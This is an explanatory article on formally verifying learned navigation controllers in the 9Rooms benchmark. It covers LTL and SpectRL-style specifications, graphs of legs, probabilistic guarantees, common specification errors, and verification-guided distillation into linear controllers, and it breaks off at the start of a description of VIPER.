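# Formal verification of learned controllers that navigate repeated multi-room tasks

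## What it means to verify a controller that circles through rooms

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that a computer has tuned by trial and error to turn what a machine observes into its next action. Formally verifying the controller means proving that the machine will do what its task requires in every situation that a stated model allows. A common test problem is navigation through rooms, where an agent (a real or simulated robot) has to get from room to room without touching a wall. In the harder version, the agent circles endlessly through the same few rooms in the same order, and the proof has to cover every lap.

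Researchers seek proofs about learned controllers because of how these controllers fail. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that neural networks can become unsafe under rare conditions, and that the lack of rigorous guarantees has limited the use of such controllers where mistakes have serious consequences.

### The 9Rooms environment

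The running example is 9Rooms, in the form that it has in the work of Wang and Zhu, *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (2025). A square floor, three units on a side, holds nine rooms in three rows of three. The agent is a point with a position s in [0, 3] × [0, 3]. It starts somewhere in the small square [0.4, 0.6] × [0.4, 0.6], the middle of the bottom-left room, and at each time step it moves by the rule

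s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.1 · min(max(a(t), −1), 1) + w(t).

Here a(t) is the action, a pair of numbers, one for each axis. The min and max clip each number to the range from −1 to 1, so the action can move the agent at most 0.1 units along either axis in one step. The last term, w(t), is random noise drawn anew at each step from a triangular distribution, which makes small disturbances more likely than large ones. *VeRecycle* (2025), a paper that uses the same rooms, limits the noise to 0.005 along each axis and makes the walls 0.05 thick along the border and 0.1 thick elsewhere. The walls, red in the drawings, are unsafe areas. The agent does not bounce off them, and any position inside a wall counts as a failure.

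The task sends the agent first to room (1,2), which is beside the start, and then around rooms (3,2), (3,3), (2,3) and (2,2) forever. These four rooms form a block in the top-right corner. The agent "reaches" a room when it reaches the target region at the room's centre. A leg is the trip from one target region to the next, and a lap is the four repeated legs. If each target is a square 0.2 units wide, as in *VeRecycle*, each leg of the lap takes at least eight steps, so a lap takes at least 32.

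A proof about 9Rooms applies only to this model, which, for instance, records positions only at whole time steps. With *VeRecycle*'s numbers, an agent just short of an inner wall could move 0.105 units in one step, given a full push and a full shove. The wall is 0.1 units thick, so the agent could cross it without any recorded position lying inside it, whereas a real robot would hit the wall.

### Controller and closed loop

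Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train the controller, which most papers call a policy. The designer describes the environment by its states, its actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each step. A training program then runs the agent repeatedly and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In 9Rooms, the reward falls with distance from the target and with any intrusion into a wall. The trained network scores well on average but can still collide occasionally. Wang and Zhu trained a network this way for the leg from room (2,2) to room (3,2), which closes the lap, and it ran into the wall.

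The network has to be checked together with its environment, because each action changes the agent's position and the new position determines the next action. Controller and environment together form the closed loop, and the task's requirements apply to this loop. Many existing tools check only the network. They take a set of possible observations and show that the network never picks a forbidden action for any of them, such as driving forward with an obstacle straight ahead. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and warn that a controller can pass such a check at every step and still break the safety rule later, because small errors add up.

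Because of the noise in 9Rooms, an agent has to keep observing its position and correcting its course if it is to circle forever. If it instead replayed a fixed list of actions that traces a perfect lap, noise of 0.005 per step in the same direction would carry it 0.5 units off course in 100 steps, or about three laps. That is the distance from the middle of a room to the middle of its wall.

### What must hold, and for how long

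The task has two kinds of requirement. Safety means that something bad never happens, in this case that the agent's position never lies in a wall. Task completion, which the literature calls liveness, means that something good does happen, such as the agent arriving at the next room. Neither implies the other. For example, a controller that hovers in the middle of the first room and corrects for noise is safe but never completes the task. The combined requirement, reaching a target without entering an unsafe region on the way, is called reach-avoid.

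The horizon is the number of steps for which the requirement has to hold. With a bounded horizon, say the 20 or 30 steps of one leg, a verifier can follow the agent step by step to the end. An unbounded horizon has no last step, so the proof has to cover all laps at once. Wang and Zhu do this for 9Rooms by showing that every lap ends inside the set of states from which the next lap may safely begin.

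### The verifier's possible answers

A verifier is a program that takes a model of the environment, a controller and a requirement, and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that every run the model allows meets the requirement. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, such as a starting position and a sequence of pushes that make the agent hit a wall. "Unknown" means that the program could neither prove nor refute the requirement.

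A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a requirement that fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the requirement. A proof requires soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation. Even the step-wise question about a single network is NP-hard, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with network size.

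Most tools therefore over-approximate the reachable set, which is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at a given step, over all allowed starts and shoves. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so the tool computes a simpler set that certainly contains it. If the simpler set stays clear of the walls, so does the agent. If it lies entirely inside a wall, the agent is certain to crash. If it partly overlaps a wall, the agent may be unable to reach any position in the overlap, so the tool returns "unknown".

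A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this can go wrong. A wall begins at x = 0.95, the agent starts between 0.80 and 0.86, and the controller brakes as the agent gets closer, with action 5 · (0.88 − x). This controller is always safe because the agent settles to within 0.01 of 0.88. The verification tool in this example represents position and action as two separate intervals and adds them at every step.

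| After step | Where the agent can really be | What the interval calculation gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 to 0.860 | 0.800 to 0.860 |
| 1 | 0.835 to 0.875 | 0.805 to 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.852 to 0.883 | 0.787 to 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.861 to 0.887 | 0.748 to 0.999 |

The true set shrinks while the computed set grows, and at the third step the computed set reaches the wall. The error arises because the computation pairs the rightmost position with the strongest push to the right, which never occur together under this controller. A common remedy is to split the starting interval into pieces and follow each one separately. Using three pieces triples the computation and resolves the third step, but the check still fails at the fourth. No amount of splitting gets the check past the sixth step, because the noise alone is enough to make the computed set grow. An answer of "unknown" can therefore result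 from the tool's arithmetic rather than a fault in the controller, and tools for long tasks need a representation that preserves the link between position and action.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

Testing is good at giving one of the three answers, that a controller is unsafe, because a single run that ends in a wall proves it. Safety is harder to establish by testing, since a controller that succeeds in some runs may still fail in others.

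Suppose an engineer watches 1,000 laps and sees no failure. If each lap fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3% per lap, but this evidence doesn't support a tighter limit at that confidence level. A controller with a 0.3% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of surviving the next 1,000 laps and a one in ten trillion chance of surviving 10,000. Three million clean laps would lower the limit to one failure in a million laps, but for any p above zero, the chance of surviving n laps still approaches zero as n grows. A controller that must run forever without failing therefore needs p = 0, and no finite number of clean laps can distinguish that from a very small p.

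The calculation also makes testing look more reliable than it is, because it treats laps as independent. In an endless run, each lap starts where the last one ended. A controller that finishes every lap slightly further to the right than it started might complete hundreds of laps before it hits a wall, and 1,000 separate one-lap tests from the usual starting region would miss the fault.

Task completion is also hard to verify. A collision happens at a definite step, but an agent that has not arrived after 500 steps may still arrive later. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* that statistical methods usually do not apply to such requirements, because only an infinite run could show a violation. Setting a deadline for each leg removes this particular problem.

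Some work presented as verification also relies on samples. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) prove that a chain of controllers completes its task with at least a computed probability, provided that the success probabilities used for the individual parts are true lower bounds. They then estimate those probabilities from 300 runs per part, started from randomly chosen entry states. The theorem requires the success probability from the worst entry state, but the runs measure something closer to the average, and the paper acknowledges that the estimates are rough. They may well be good enough for the paper's purpose, a single trip that should succeed 95% of the time, but they would not be for an endless task. Even if all 300 runs succeed, the failure rate per leg could still be 1%, and a controller with four legs per lap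 would then have only an even chance of completing 17 laps in a row.

A proof can demand more of a controller than practice does. If the noise follows a triangular distribution, a disturbance of at least 90% of the maximum in a given direction occurs about once in 200 steps. Eight in a row, enough to last a whole leg, would take more than 10^18 attempts on average. A proof that allows any noise within the bounds must still cover that case, so a controller can fail verification because of runs that will almost certainly never occur. Methods that bound the probability of failure are less strict, but even a small chance of failure on each lap accumulates over an unlimited number of laps, as it does in testing.

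### The room benchmarks and their history

The agent in 9Rooms can be at any point on the floor of a three-by-three grid of rooms. This gives it infinitely many possible states, so a verifier has to reason about regions rather than individual states.

True grids are a different and older family. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a four-room grid in which the agent looks for a key and then a car, a variant of a rooms task that Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) still uses a grid of this kind. It trains agents in FourRooms, a 19 × 19 grid from the MiniGrid collection, where they can only turn left, turn right or move forward. With four headings per cell, a given layout has fewer than 1,500 combinations of position and heading,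 and a computer can list them all. Bumping into a wall does no harm because the agent stays where it is. Learning can still be unreliable on a grid this small. On layouts they had not seen in training, agents with separately trained skills and a hand-written plan reached the goal 55.5% of the time, while agents trained on the whole task at once reached it 2% of the time.

In some labyrinths, the rooms also contain lava, and touching it ends the task in failure. The labyrinth of Neary and colleagues has two versions. The MiniGrid version has 1,600 states, and each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by another. In the continuous version, the controller rolls a ball by applying forces to it. A physics engine computes the ball's motion, so no short formula like the one for 9Rooms can be given to a verifier.

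The rooms with continuous positions go back to *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2020), which used 9-Rooms and a larger 16-Rooms as continuous variants of standard grid benchmarks. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) added the tasks that later work built on. Its agent chooses a speed and a direction and moves without noise. The tasks are finite, and a typical one is to go to the top-left or the bottom-right room and then to the top-right one while avoiding an obstacle. The closest task to a lap is a single trip to the top-left corner and back. It already shows one difficulty of circling, because at the same position midway the agent must go up on the way out and down on the way back, so the controller has to remember which leg it is on. The paper estimated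 success rates by sampling and did not prove anything about individual controllers.

Žikelić and colleagues added the noise in 2023 and named the result Stochastic Nine Rooms. The task was one trip from the bottom-left room to the top-right one, and the guarantee was a lower bound on the probability of success. A network trained on the whole trip at once occasionally hit a wall, and their verifier timed out on it. Their printed formula multiplies the noise by 0.1, so the same noise would move the agent only a tenth as far as in Wang and Zhu's version, which puts the noise outside that factor. *VeRecycle* also puts it outside, so the 2023 formula is probably a misprint, but comparing results across these papers still requires checking the code.

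In 2025 Wang and Zhu reused the rooms and the noise but replaced the single trip with an endless circuit of four rooms, and they required guaranteed success for every noise value within the bounds. The specification language of the 2021 paper could not express such a task. Jothimurugan and colleagues had listed repetition as a feature to be added later, and Wang and Zhu added an operator for it.

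## Writing the endless task as a specification

An instruction such as "go round the four rooms forever without touching a wall" leaves open whether the agent may go in either direction, or shuttle between two rooms a hundred times before moving on. A specification settles such questions by defining exactly which runs succeed. A run is the endless sequence of positions s(0), s(1), s(2), … that the closed loop produces.

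### Linear temporal logic

The usual language for endless tasks is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977. It starts from statements that are true or false at a single time step. For 9Rooms, call the target regions of rooms (3,2), (3,3), (2,3) and (2,2) A, B, C and D, in the order of the lap. In a formula, the letter A is true at a step if the agent is in region A at that step, and "wall" is true if the agent is inside a wall. The ordinary connectives are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies). LTL adds four operators about time:

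- X A, "next": A is true one step later.
- F A, "eventually": A is true now or at some later step.
- G A, "always": A is true now and at every later step.
- A U B, "until": B is true now or at some later step, and A is true at every step before that.

The safety half of the task is then G ¬wall. A single visit to A is F A. Endless visits are G F A, which means that at every step a visit to A is still to come, so the agent visits A infinitely often. The reverse order, F G A, means that the agent enters A at some point and never leaves.

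*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) combines the operators to specify a task for a robot on an office floor. The robot must visit two offices infinitely often (G F office1 ∧ G F office2), stay out of the conference room whenever that room is busy (G(busy → ¬conference)), and go to the break room at least once (F break).

### Fixing the order of the rooms

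The obvious formula for the lap, G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G F C ∧ G F D ∧ G ¬wall, doesn't fix the order of the rooms. An agent can satisfy it by circling backwards or by visiting the rooms in a new random order on every lap. In some benchmarks, this freedom is intentional. The endless tasks in *SpecRLBench* (2026), a collection of tasks for testing learned controllers, combine "infinitely often" conditions with regions to avoid and set no order among the visits.

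Nesting the visits, as in G F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))), does not force the agent to make them in order. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, list this formula as "sequenced patrolling" in a catalogue of 22 patterns that they drew from 245 mission requirements in robotics papers. They note that it doesn't stop the agent from visiting a later room early. On an endless run, it is equivalent to the unordered formula. If the agent visits all four rooms infinitely often, then after any step there is a visit to A, after that a visit to B, and so on, whatever happens in between.

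"Until" fixes the order. Menghi and colleagues show this for a single trip to a kitchen and then an office. The formula F(kitchen ∧ F office) still permits an early visit to the office, and adding (¬office) U kitchen rules that out. For the lap, the same idea gives one clause per leg:

- G(A → ((¬C ∧ ¬D) U B))
- G(B → ((¬D ∧ ¬A) U C))
- G(C → ((¬A ∧ ¬B) U D))
- G(D → ((¬B ∧ ¬C) U A))

The first clause requires an agent in A to reach B and to stay out of C and D until it does. The agent may stay in A for several steps, which is necessary because a region 0.2 units wide can take more than one step to leave. An agent going backwards violates the clause as soon as it enters D. The full specification also needs G ¬wall and F A, which starts the lap. If P is the target region of room (1,2), adding (¬A) U P requires the agent to visit P before it first visits A.

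### The language of Wang and Zhu

Formulas like these are easy to get wrong, and Wang and Zhu replace them with a small language of five constructs. Its basic statements, called predicates, combine linear inequalities on the position with "and" and "or". For example, if targets are 0.2 wide, the predicate for the centre of room (3,3) is x ≥ 2.4 ∧ x ≤ 2.6 ∧ y ≥ 2.4 ∧ y ≤ 2.6. In the table, φ is a predicate and ψ is a task.

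| Construct | A run satisfies it if |
|---|---|
| achieve φ | φ is true at some step |
| ψ ensure φ | the run satisfies ψ, and φ is true throughout |
| ψ1; ψ2 | a first part of the run satisfies ψ1 and the part after it satisfies ψ2 |
| ψ1 or ψ2 | the run satisfies at least one of the two |
| repeat ψ | the run splits into endlessly many consecutive parts that each satisfy ψ |

The 9Rooms task takes one line:

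(Room(1,2); repeat (Room(3,2); Room(3,3); Room(2,3); Room(2,2))) ensure OutsideWall

Here Room(x,y) is short for "achieve the centre of room (x,y)", and OutsideWall is true wherever there is no wall. Nothing can follow a repeat, and one repeat cannot contain another. Tasks also cannot be joined with "and", so a user who wants two rooms visited in either order must write out both orders and join them with "or".

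The line allows travel in either direction, because the semicolon requires only that the second visit come later and permits other visits in between. An agent that circles backwards visits A, D, C, B, A, D, C, B, A, D, and this list contains A, B, C and D in the right order. Three backward laps therefore count as one forward lap. Wang and Zhu's verified agent goes round in the intended order because its controller runs the legs in a fixed sequence.

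The language can express the stricter task if each leg has its own safety condition, such as "achieve B ensure (outside C and outside D)". *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) defines subtasks this way. When several next regions are possible, the agent must reach one and avoid the others.

### SpectRL, the ancestor without repeat

The first four constructs come from SpectRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. In their example, a robot must go to q and then to p while avoiding an obstacle and keeping some fuel in the tank. They designed the language so that a program could compute training rewards from it, including partial credit for finishing part of a task. SpectRL is still used in this form, for instance in *Decoupled Behavioral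 Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026).

A SpectRL task is finite, so an endless run satisfies it as soon as some finite first part does, whatever happens afterwards. A robot that reaches p safely and then drives into the obstacle has still completed its task. Without repeat, a user can only approximate endless circling by writing the lap out many times. Wang and Zhu wrote it out five times to test an older learning method on their tasks. That method needed about ten times as much training data as their own, partly because it relearned the same legs for each copy.

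In LTL terms, the extended language expresses sequences as F(φ1 ∧ X F φ2), safety conditions as G φ3, and endless repetition as G F(φ1 ∧ X F φ2). The last formula uses the same nested pattern as before, so it also doesn't fix the order in which φ1 and φ2 recur. Wang and Zhu list the restriction to this fragment of LTL as a limitation, but it allows every task in the language to be translated into a graph whose edges are short reach-avoid problems.

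### The graph of legs

Each vertex of the graph is a region of positions. Each edge is a move from one region to another, labeled with the safety condition that must hold during the move. The translation for 9Rooms is as follows, where S is the starting square.

1. "Achieve A" becomes two vertices and an edge, S → A. The target A is the final vertex.
2. A semicolon joins two graphs. The program draws an edge from the final vertex of the first graph to the first target of the second, and deletes the second graph's own starting vertex. Three semicolons give S → A → B → C → D, with D as the final vertex.
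3. "Repeat" adds a back edge from the final vertex to the first target, in this case D → A. The final vertex is now A, and a run has to pass through it infinitely often.
4. The semicolon after room (1,2) puts P in front of the loop, so the graph begins S → P → A.
5. "Ensure OutsideWall" attaches the condition OutsideWall to every edge.

The resulting graph has six vertices and six edges, with two edges leading into the lap and four forming it. An "or" would merge the starting vertices of two graphs, creating branches. A 16-room task from Wang and Zhu uses an "or" to give the agent two alternative circuits, and a search over the graph chooses between them.

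A run satisfies the graph if it follows an endless path through the graph that visits a final vertex infinitely often. This means there are time steps i0 ≤ i1 ≤ i2 ≤ … at which the agent is in the successive regions of the path, and the safety condition of each edge holds between the corresponding steps. Wang and Zhu prove that a run satisfies the specification exactly when it satisfies the graph.

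Jothimurugan and colleagues proved the same for SpectRL in 2021 and showed that the number of vertices grows in proportion to the length of the specification. Their graphs contain no cycles, so every path ends. The back edge makes the task endless, and it also creates the main difficulty of the proof, because the region where one lap ends is the region where the next begins.

### Büchi automata

The classical way to handle an LTL formula is to translate it into a Büchi automaton, a simple machine that monitors a run. The automaton has finitely many internal states, some of which count as accepting. At each time step, it reads which basic statements are true and moves to its next state according to a fixed table. It accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

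The smallest useful example is an automaton with two states. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the formula G F(x ≤ 0), where x is a position on a line. The automaton moves to its accepting state whenever x ≤ 0 and to the other state otherwise, so it accepts exactly those runs in which x ≤ 0 infinitely often.

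For the two-office task of Manganaris and colleagues, the automaton has three states: one for when the first office is due, one for when the second is due, and an accepting state for when both have been visited. The same design for four rooms has five states. It tracks visits to A, B, C and D in that order and ignores visits out of turn. It is still correct for the unordered formula, because the formula requires every room to be visited repeatedly, so the room that is due will eventually be visited. Enforcing the order requires a trap, a non-accepting state with no way out, which the automaton enters whenever the agent enters a region out of turn. Entering a wall also leads to the trap.

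Automata can express more than the graph of legs can. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, although some formulas need a nondeterministic one. For F G A, the automaton has to guess the step from which the agent stays in A for good, and a wrong guess leads to the trap.

Wang and Zhu prefer the graph because an automaton doesn't divide the task into separate legs. The automaton state "B is due" lasts from the visit to A until the visit to B, wherever the agent goes in between, and it has no set region of starting positions. Each vertex of the graph is such a region, so the edge A → B is a self-contained problem of reaching B from any position in A without touching a wall. With an automaton, a verifier has to track pairs of a position and an internal state, which is simplest on a finite grid.

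### Every run, probability one, probability at least p

A specification classifies each run as a success or a failure. A claim about a controller must also state how many of its runs succeed, and such claims appear in the literature in three strengths.

Wang and Zhu make the strongest claim, that every run succeeds for all starting positions and all noise within the bounds. A weaker claim is that runs succeed with probability one, or "almost surely", which allows failing runs to exist as long as their total probability is zero. The weakest claim is that runs succeed with probability at least p. Žikelić and colleagues write this requirement as a pair (φ, p), where φ is the specification, and require the bound to hold from every starting position.

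The first two differ when the target region is very small. Suppose region A were a square 0.005 units wide, and the noise could push the agent up to 0.005 units either way along each axis. With any controller, the noise in some runs pushes the agent out of the square at every attempt, so no controller reaches A in every run. But if the triangular noise is independent on the two axes, a controller that aims at the centre at each step hits the square about 56% of the time. The probability of missing forever is zero, so with probability one the agent reaches A and can return infinitely often.

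For the third strength, Henzinger and colleagues use a random walk that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random number between −2 and 1, so the walk drifts downwards and normally satisfies G F(x ≤ 0). If it ever passes 100, it stops for good and fails. The probability of success is therefore below one, but by less than 10^−60.

Success probabilities strictly between zero and one are less common for endless tasks than for single trips, because a fixed chance of failure on every lap reduces the probability to zero. An intermediate value requires a risk that occurs before the first lap or shrinks over the run, as in the random walk, which tends to move further from 100.

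Proof methods for the weaker claims are recent. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) gave the first certificate of its kind for endless properties in general. The certificate is a function that meets checkable conditions, which imply that the specification holds with probability one. A year later, Henzinger and colleagues extended the approach, which had been limited to probability one, to probability at least p.

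### How specifications go wrong

A verifier proves what the specification states, so a mistake in the specification can produce a correct proof of the wrong property.

A property holds vacuously when the situation it describes never arises. The standard example, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) uses, is "every request is eventually acknowledged", which is true of a system that never makes a request. The four clauses that fix the order of the lap can also hold vacuously. An agent that hovers in the starting room satisfies all four, because it never enters A, B, C or D. The clauses that start the lap, (¬A) U P and F A, rule out this behavior, since the first requires a visit to P and the second a visit to A. Replacing the right-hand side of a clause with "false" and running the verifier again reveals whether the clause holds vacuously. If G(A → false) also holds, the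 agent never enters A, so the original clause had no effect. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as standard.

A mistyped starting region causes a similar error. If the region is written as x ≥ 0.6 ∧ x ≤ 0.4, no position satisfies it, so any claim about all runs from that region is vacuously true. Trying to simulate a single run exposes the mistake, since there is no position to start from.

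To make an agent stay in a yellow region, Wang and Zhu write "achieve Yellow; repeat (achieve Yellow ensure Yellow)". Their printed definition of "ensure" inside a repeat covers every step of a part except the last, so taken literally it lets the agent leave the region at every second step. Their verification of a leg closes this gap by also requiring the last position to lie in the target region.

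A target region can be too small to guarantee that the agent returns to it. With noise of up to 0.005 units in either direction, the agent's possible positions after any step span at least 0.01 units along each axis, so no verifier can prove that every run reaches a target narrower than that. A somewhat wider target may still fail, because the set of positions the verifier computes is larger than the true set. Typically, simulated agents complete their laps without trouble, but the verifier returns "unknown" for the last leg of the lap because its computed set extends past the edge of the target. *VeRecycle*'s targets are 0.2 units wide, 20 times the minimum.

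Regions can also be too large. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives a 9-rooms example in which the region between two legs contains a trap from which the agent cannot recover. The first leg can succeed by ending in the trap, and the second leg then fails. A symptom of this problem is that a leg's failures all start from the same part of its entry region. The paper's program, AutoSpec, samples runs to find such parts and cuts them out. It can also add an intermediate stop or enlarge the unsafe area. Every run that satisfies the changed specification also satisfies the original, so these repairs cannot weaken the task. The success rates that guide the repairs are estimates from samples.

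The last error produces no symptom in the verifier. G ¬wall applies only to recorded time steps, so it doesn't restrict what happens between them. In 9Rooms, noise can carry an agent through a thin wall, but it can cut across a corner even without noise. Suppose a wall beside a doorway fills the area 0.95 ≤ x ≤ 1.05, y ≥ 0.60. The agent is at (0.94, 0.64) and moves 0.1 to the right and 0.1 down, to (1.04, 0.54). Both positions are outside the wall, the first because x is below 0.95 and the second because y is below 0.60. But on a straight path between them, the agent enters the wall at (0.95, 0.63) and leaves it at (0.98, 0.60), so it spends 30% of the step inside. A thicker wall wouldn't prevent this, because the agent crosses only the corner.

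Enlarging the walls in the specification solves this problem. A lemma in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) shows that an agent stays safe between recorded steps if, at each of them, it is at least as far from every unsafe area as it can travel in one step. In 9Rooms that distance is 0.105 units along each axis, including noise. Half of it, 0.0525, is enough to keep the agent from entering a wall, since every point on the way is within half a step of one of the two recorded positions. With that margin, the starting position (0.94, 0.64) counts as unsafe and the verifier rejects the move. However, the margin shrinks a room with 0.9 units between its walls to 0.795 and makes every doorway 0.105 units narrower.

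Current work on robot control has the same gap. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a method for steering among hidden moving obstacles, has a continuous-time guarantee, but its program enforces the constraints only at sampled times, and the paper states that violations remain possible between samples. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) closes the gap by bounding how far the safety margin can change between samples and tightening the constraints to match.

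## Choosing and distilling the controller to be checked

Every edge in the graph of legs needs a controller. The designer can train a neural network for it and check the network directly. Alternatively, the designer can distil the network (the teacher) by training a simpler controller (the student) to imitate it, and then check the student.

Wang and Zhu distil the controller before checking it. Their original network for the last leg of the lap ran into the wall, so no sound verifier could have passed it, but the distilled version passes. The student is deliberately an imperfect copy, since a perfect one would also hit the wall.

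The more common reason to distil a controller is that neural networks are slow to verify. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, tried two tools for checking networks, Verisig and ReachNN*, on an oscillator with two state variables and a horizon of 120 steps. Each tool needed more than 100 seconds to compute the reachable set for a small two-layer network. That is acceptable for a single check but too slow for a training loop that runs the verifier after every adjustment.

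An alternative to distillation is to train controllers with verification in mind. Wu et al. (2024) did this in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* and proved safety over horizons up to ten times longer than earlier methods achieved. They also had to simplify, training several controllers for different starting states where a single one was too hard to verify.

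### A linear rule for every time step

Wang and Zhu's student is a time-varying linear controller:

action(t) = gain(t) · state(t) + bias(t)

In 9Rooms the gain is a two-by-two matrix and the bias is a pair of numbers, so the controller has six numbers for each time step, or 120 for a leg of 20 steps. At each step, it counts the steps since the leg began to look up the current gain and bias, multiplies the agent's position by the gain, and adds the bias. Its proof holds only if the step count starts at zero with the agent inside the leg's entry set.

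One linear rule for the whole leg can do little more than pull the agent towards a fixed point, which doesn't help if a wall is in the way. A controller with a new rule at each step can steer towards the doorway first and then towards the target.

Linear rules are easy to check because they preserve the link between position and action. The braking controller from the earlier one-dimensional example, 5 · (0.88 − x), is a linear rule. Substituting it into the rule of motion gives

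x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 · 5 · (0.88 − x(t)) + w(t) = 0.5 · x(t) + 0.44 + w(t).

Applied to the starting interval from 0.80 to 0.86, this substitution gives 0.84 to 0.87, and the noise widens that to 0.835 to 0.875, which is exactly the range of positions the agent can be in. The tool that treated position and action as separate intervals got 0.805 to 0.905. The substitution works only while the action stays between −1 and 1, because clipping makes the motion nonlinear beyond that range. A network can't be substituted this simply, so the verifier has to approximate its output over the whole set at every step, and the errors add up.

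### Turning a failed proof into a training signal

Wang and Zhu find the gains and biases by minimising the average squared difference between the student's action and the network's, subject to the constraint that the verifier accepts the student for this leg.

Without the constraint, this would be ordinary curve fitting. The constraint makes it harder because a failed verification doesn't indicate which way to change the 120 numbers. Wang and Zhu therefore measure how badly the proof fails. A state violates a linear inequality by the amount it exceeds the limit, or by zero if it doesn't. For two conditions joined by "and" they take the larger violation, and for "or" the smaller. They then take the largest violation over all states in the sets that the verifier computes for the leg. Suppose the final set of a leg spans 2.45 to 2.63 along the x axis and the target region ends at 2.60. If all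 other conditions hold, the violation is 0.03. A violation of zero means the proof succeeded.

A Lagrangian combines the two aims into one quantity. Write θ for all the gains and biases, D(θ) for the difference from the network and V(θ) for the violation:

L(θ, λ) = D(θ) + λ · V(θ)

The multiplier λ is the price of failing the proof. Each round of training makes two updates, with small step sizes η₁ and η₂:

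- θ ← θ − η₁ · (∇D(θ) + λ · ∇V(θ))
- λ ← λ + η₂ · V(θ)

The first update moves the student closer to both matching the network and passing the proof. While the proof fails, the second keeps increasing the penalty for failure, so the student matches the network less and less closely. Training stops when V is zero and D has stopped changing. On the leg where the network hits the wall, matching the network conflicts with passing the proof, and the growing penalty favours the proof.

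The verifier is a large program that cannot easily be differentiated, so Wang and Zhu estimate the gradient ∇V by trial. They shift all the parameters by a small random amount, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, run the verifier on both versions and compare the violations. With ten such pairs, one update takes 20 verifier runs. That is over half an hour at 100 seconds a run, but only 40 seconds at two seconds a run, so the method depends on having a student that can be checked quickly.

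Because V is measured on the verifier's sets, it includes the verifier's over-approximation. Training therefore favours controllers whose computed sets stay small, which also removes failures caused only by over-approximation. Training on failed runs couldn't remove these, since no run actually fails. But the method isn't guaranteed to succeed. According to the 2023 paper, training may settle at a violation above zero, and that outcome doesn't show whether a provable controller exists.

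### Short programs

The violation measure comes from that 2023 paper, whose tool is called VEL. It used no teacher. Reinforcement learning produced a short program directly, and VEL then adjusted the program's numbers until the proof went through. The initial program for the oscillator was:

if 28.33·x₁ + 4.23·x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0 then 6.79·x₁ − 8.56·x₂ + 0.35 else 11.01·x₁ − 13.50·x₂ + 8.71

The "else" branch pushes the system away from an obstacle, and the "then" branch takes over to bring it to the target. This program reliably reached the target in simulation, but the verifier's sets kept growing and the proof failed. Adjusting the numbers fixed this in about 26 seconds, including a final check of under two seconds.

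VEL proved programs correct on all 14 of its test tasks. Seven passed verification at the first attempt. The other seven had done well in tests and failed verification only because of over-approximation, and training on the violation repaired them. Wang and Zhu also trained networks for the same tasks and tried to verify them with Verisig and ReachNN*. On four tasks, neither tool produced a proof. For adaptive cruise control, the program took 5.6 seconds to check, while Verisig needed 1,512 seconds for the network. But for mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the program took 233 seconds and the network 52. Wang and Zhu point out that these figures compare different controllers as well as different tools.

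The paper doesn't measure how using a program instead of a network affects performance. It relies on earlier experiments in which programs of this kind earned at least as much reward as networks. VEL replaces the hard switch between branches with a smooth blend to make the program trainable, and the verifier checks this blended version. An engineer who installs the plain if-then-else version is therefore running an unverified controller.

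Wang and Zhu's 2024 paper *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* dropped the programs, used a neural network as the teacher, and introduced the linear student and the Lagrangian. They wanted a network to learn without accidents in an environment whose dynamics were initially unknown. The 2025 work applied the same distillation to the legs of endless tasks. Other forms of student include finite-state controllers extracted from recurrent networks and programs built as state machines.

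### Decision trees

The best-known students are decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests such as "is x below 0.95?", and the results lead to a leaf that holds an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which most later work on trees builds on or is compared with.

The obvious way to train a student is to record the teacher at work and fit a tree to the recordings. But the student makes small mistakes, and these lead it to states that the teacher never visited and the recordings don't cover. An older method called DAGGER corrects for this, and VIPER extends it:

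1. Run the teacher, record the states and the teacher's actions, and fit a tree to them.
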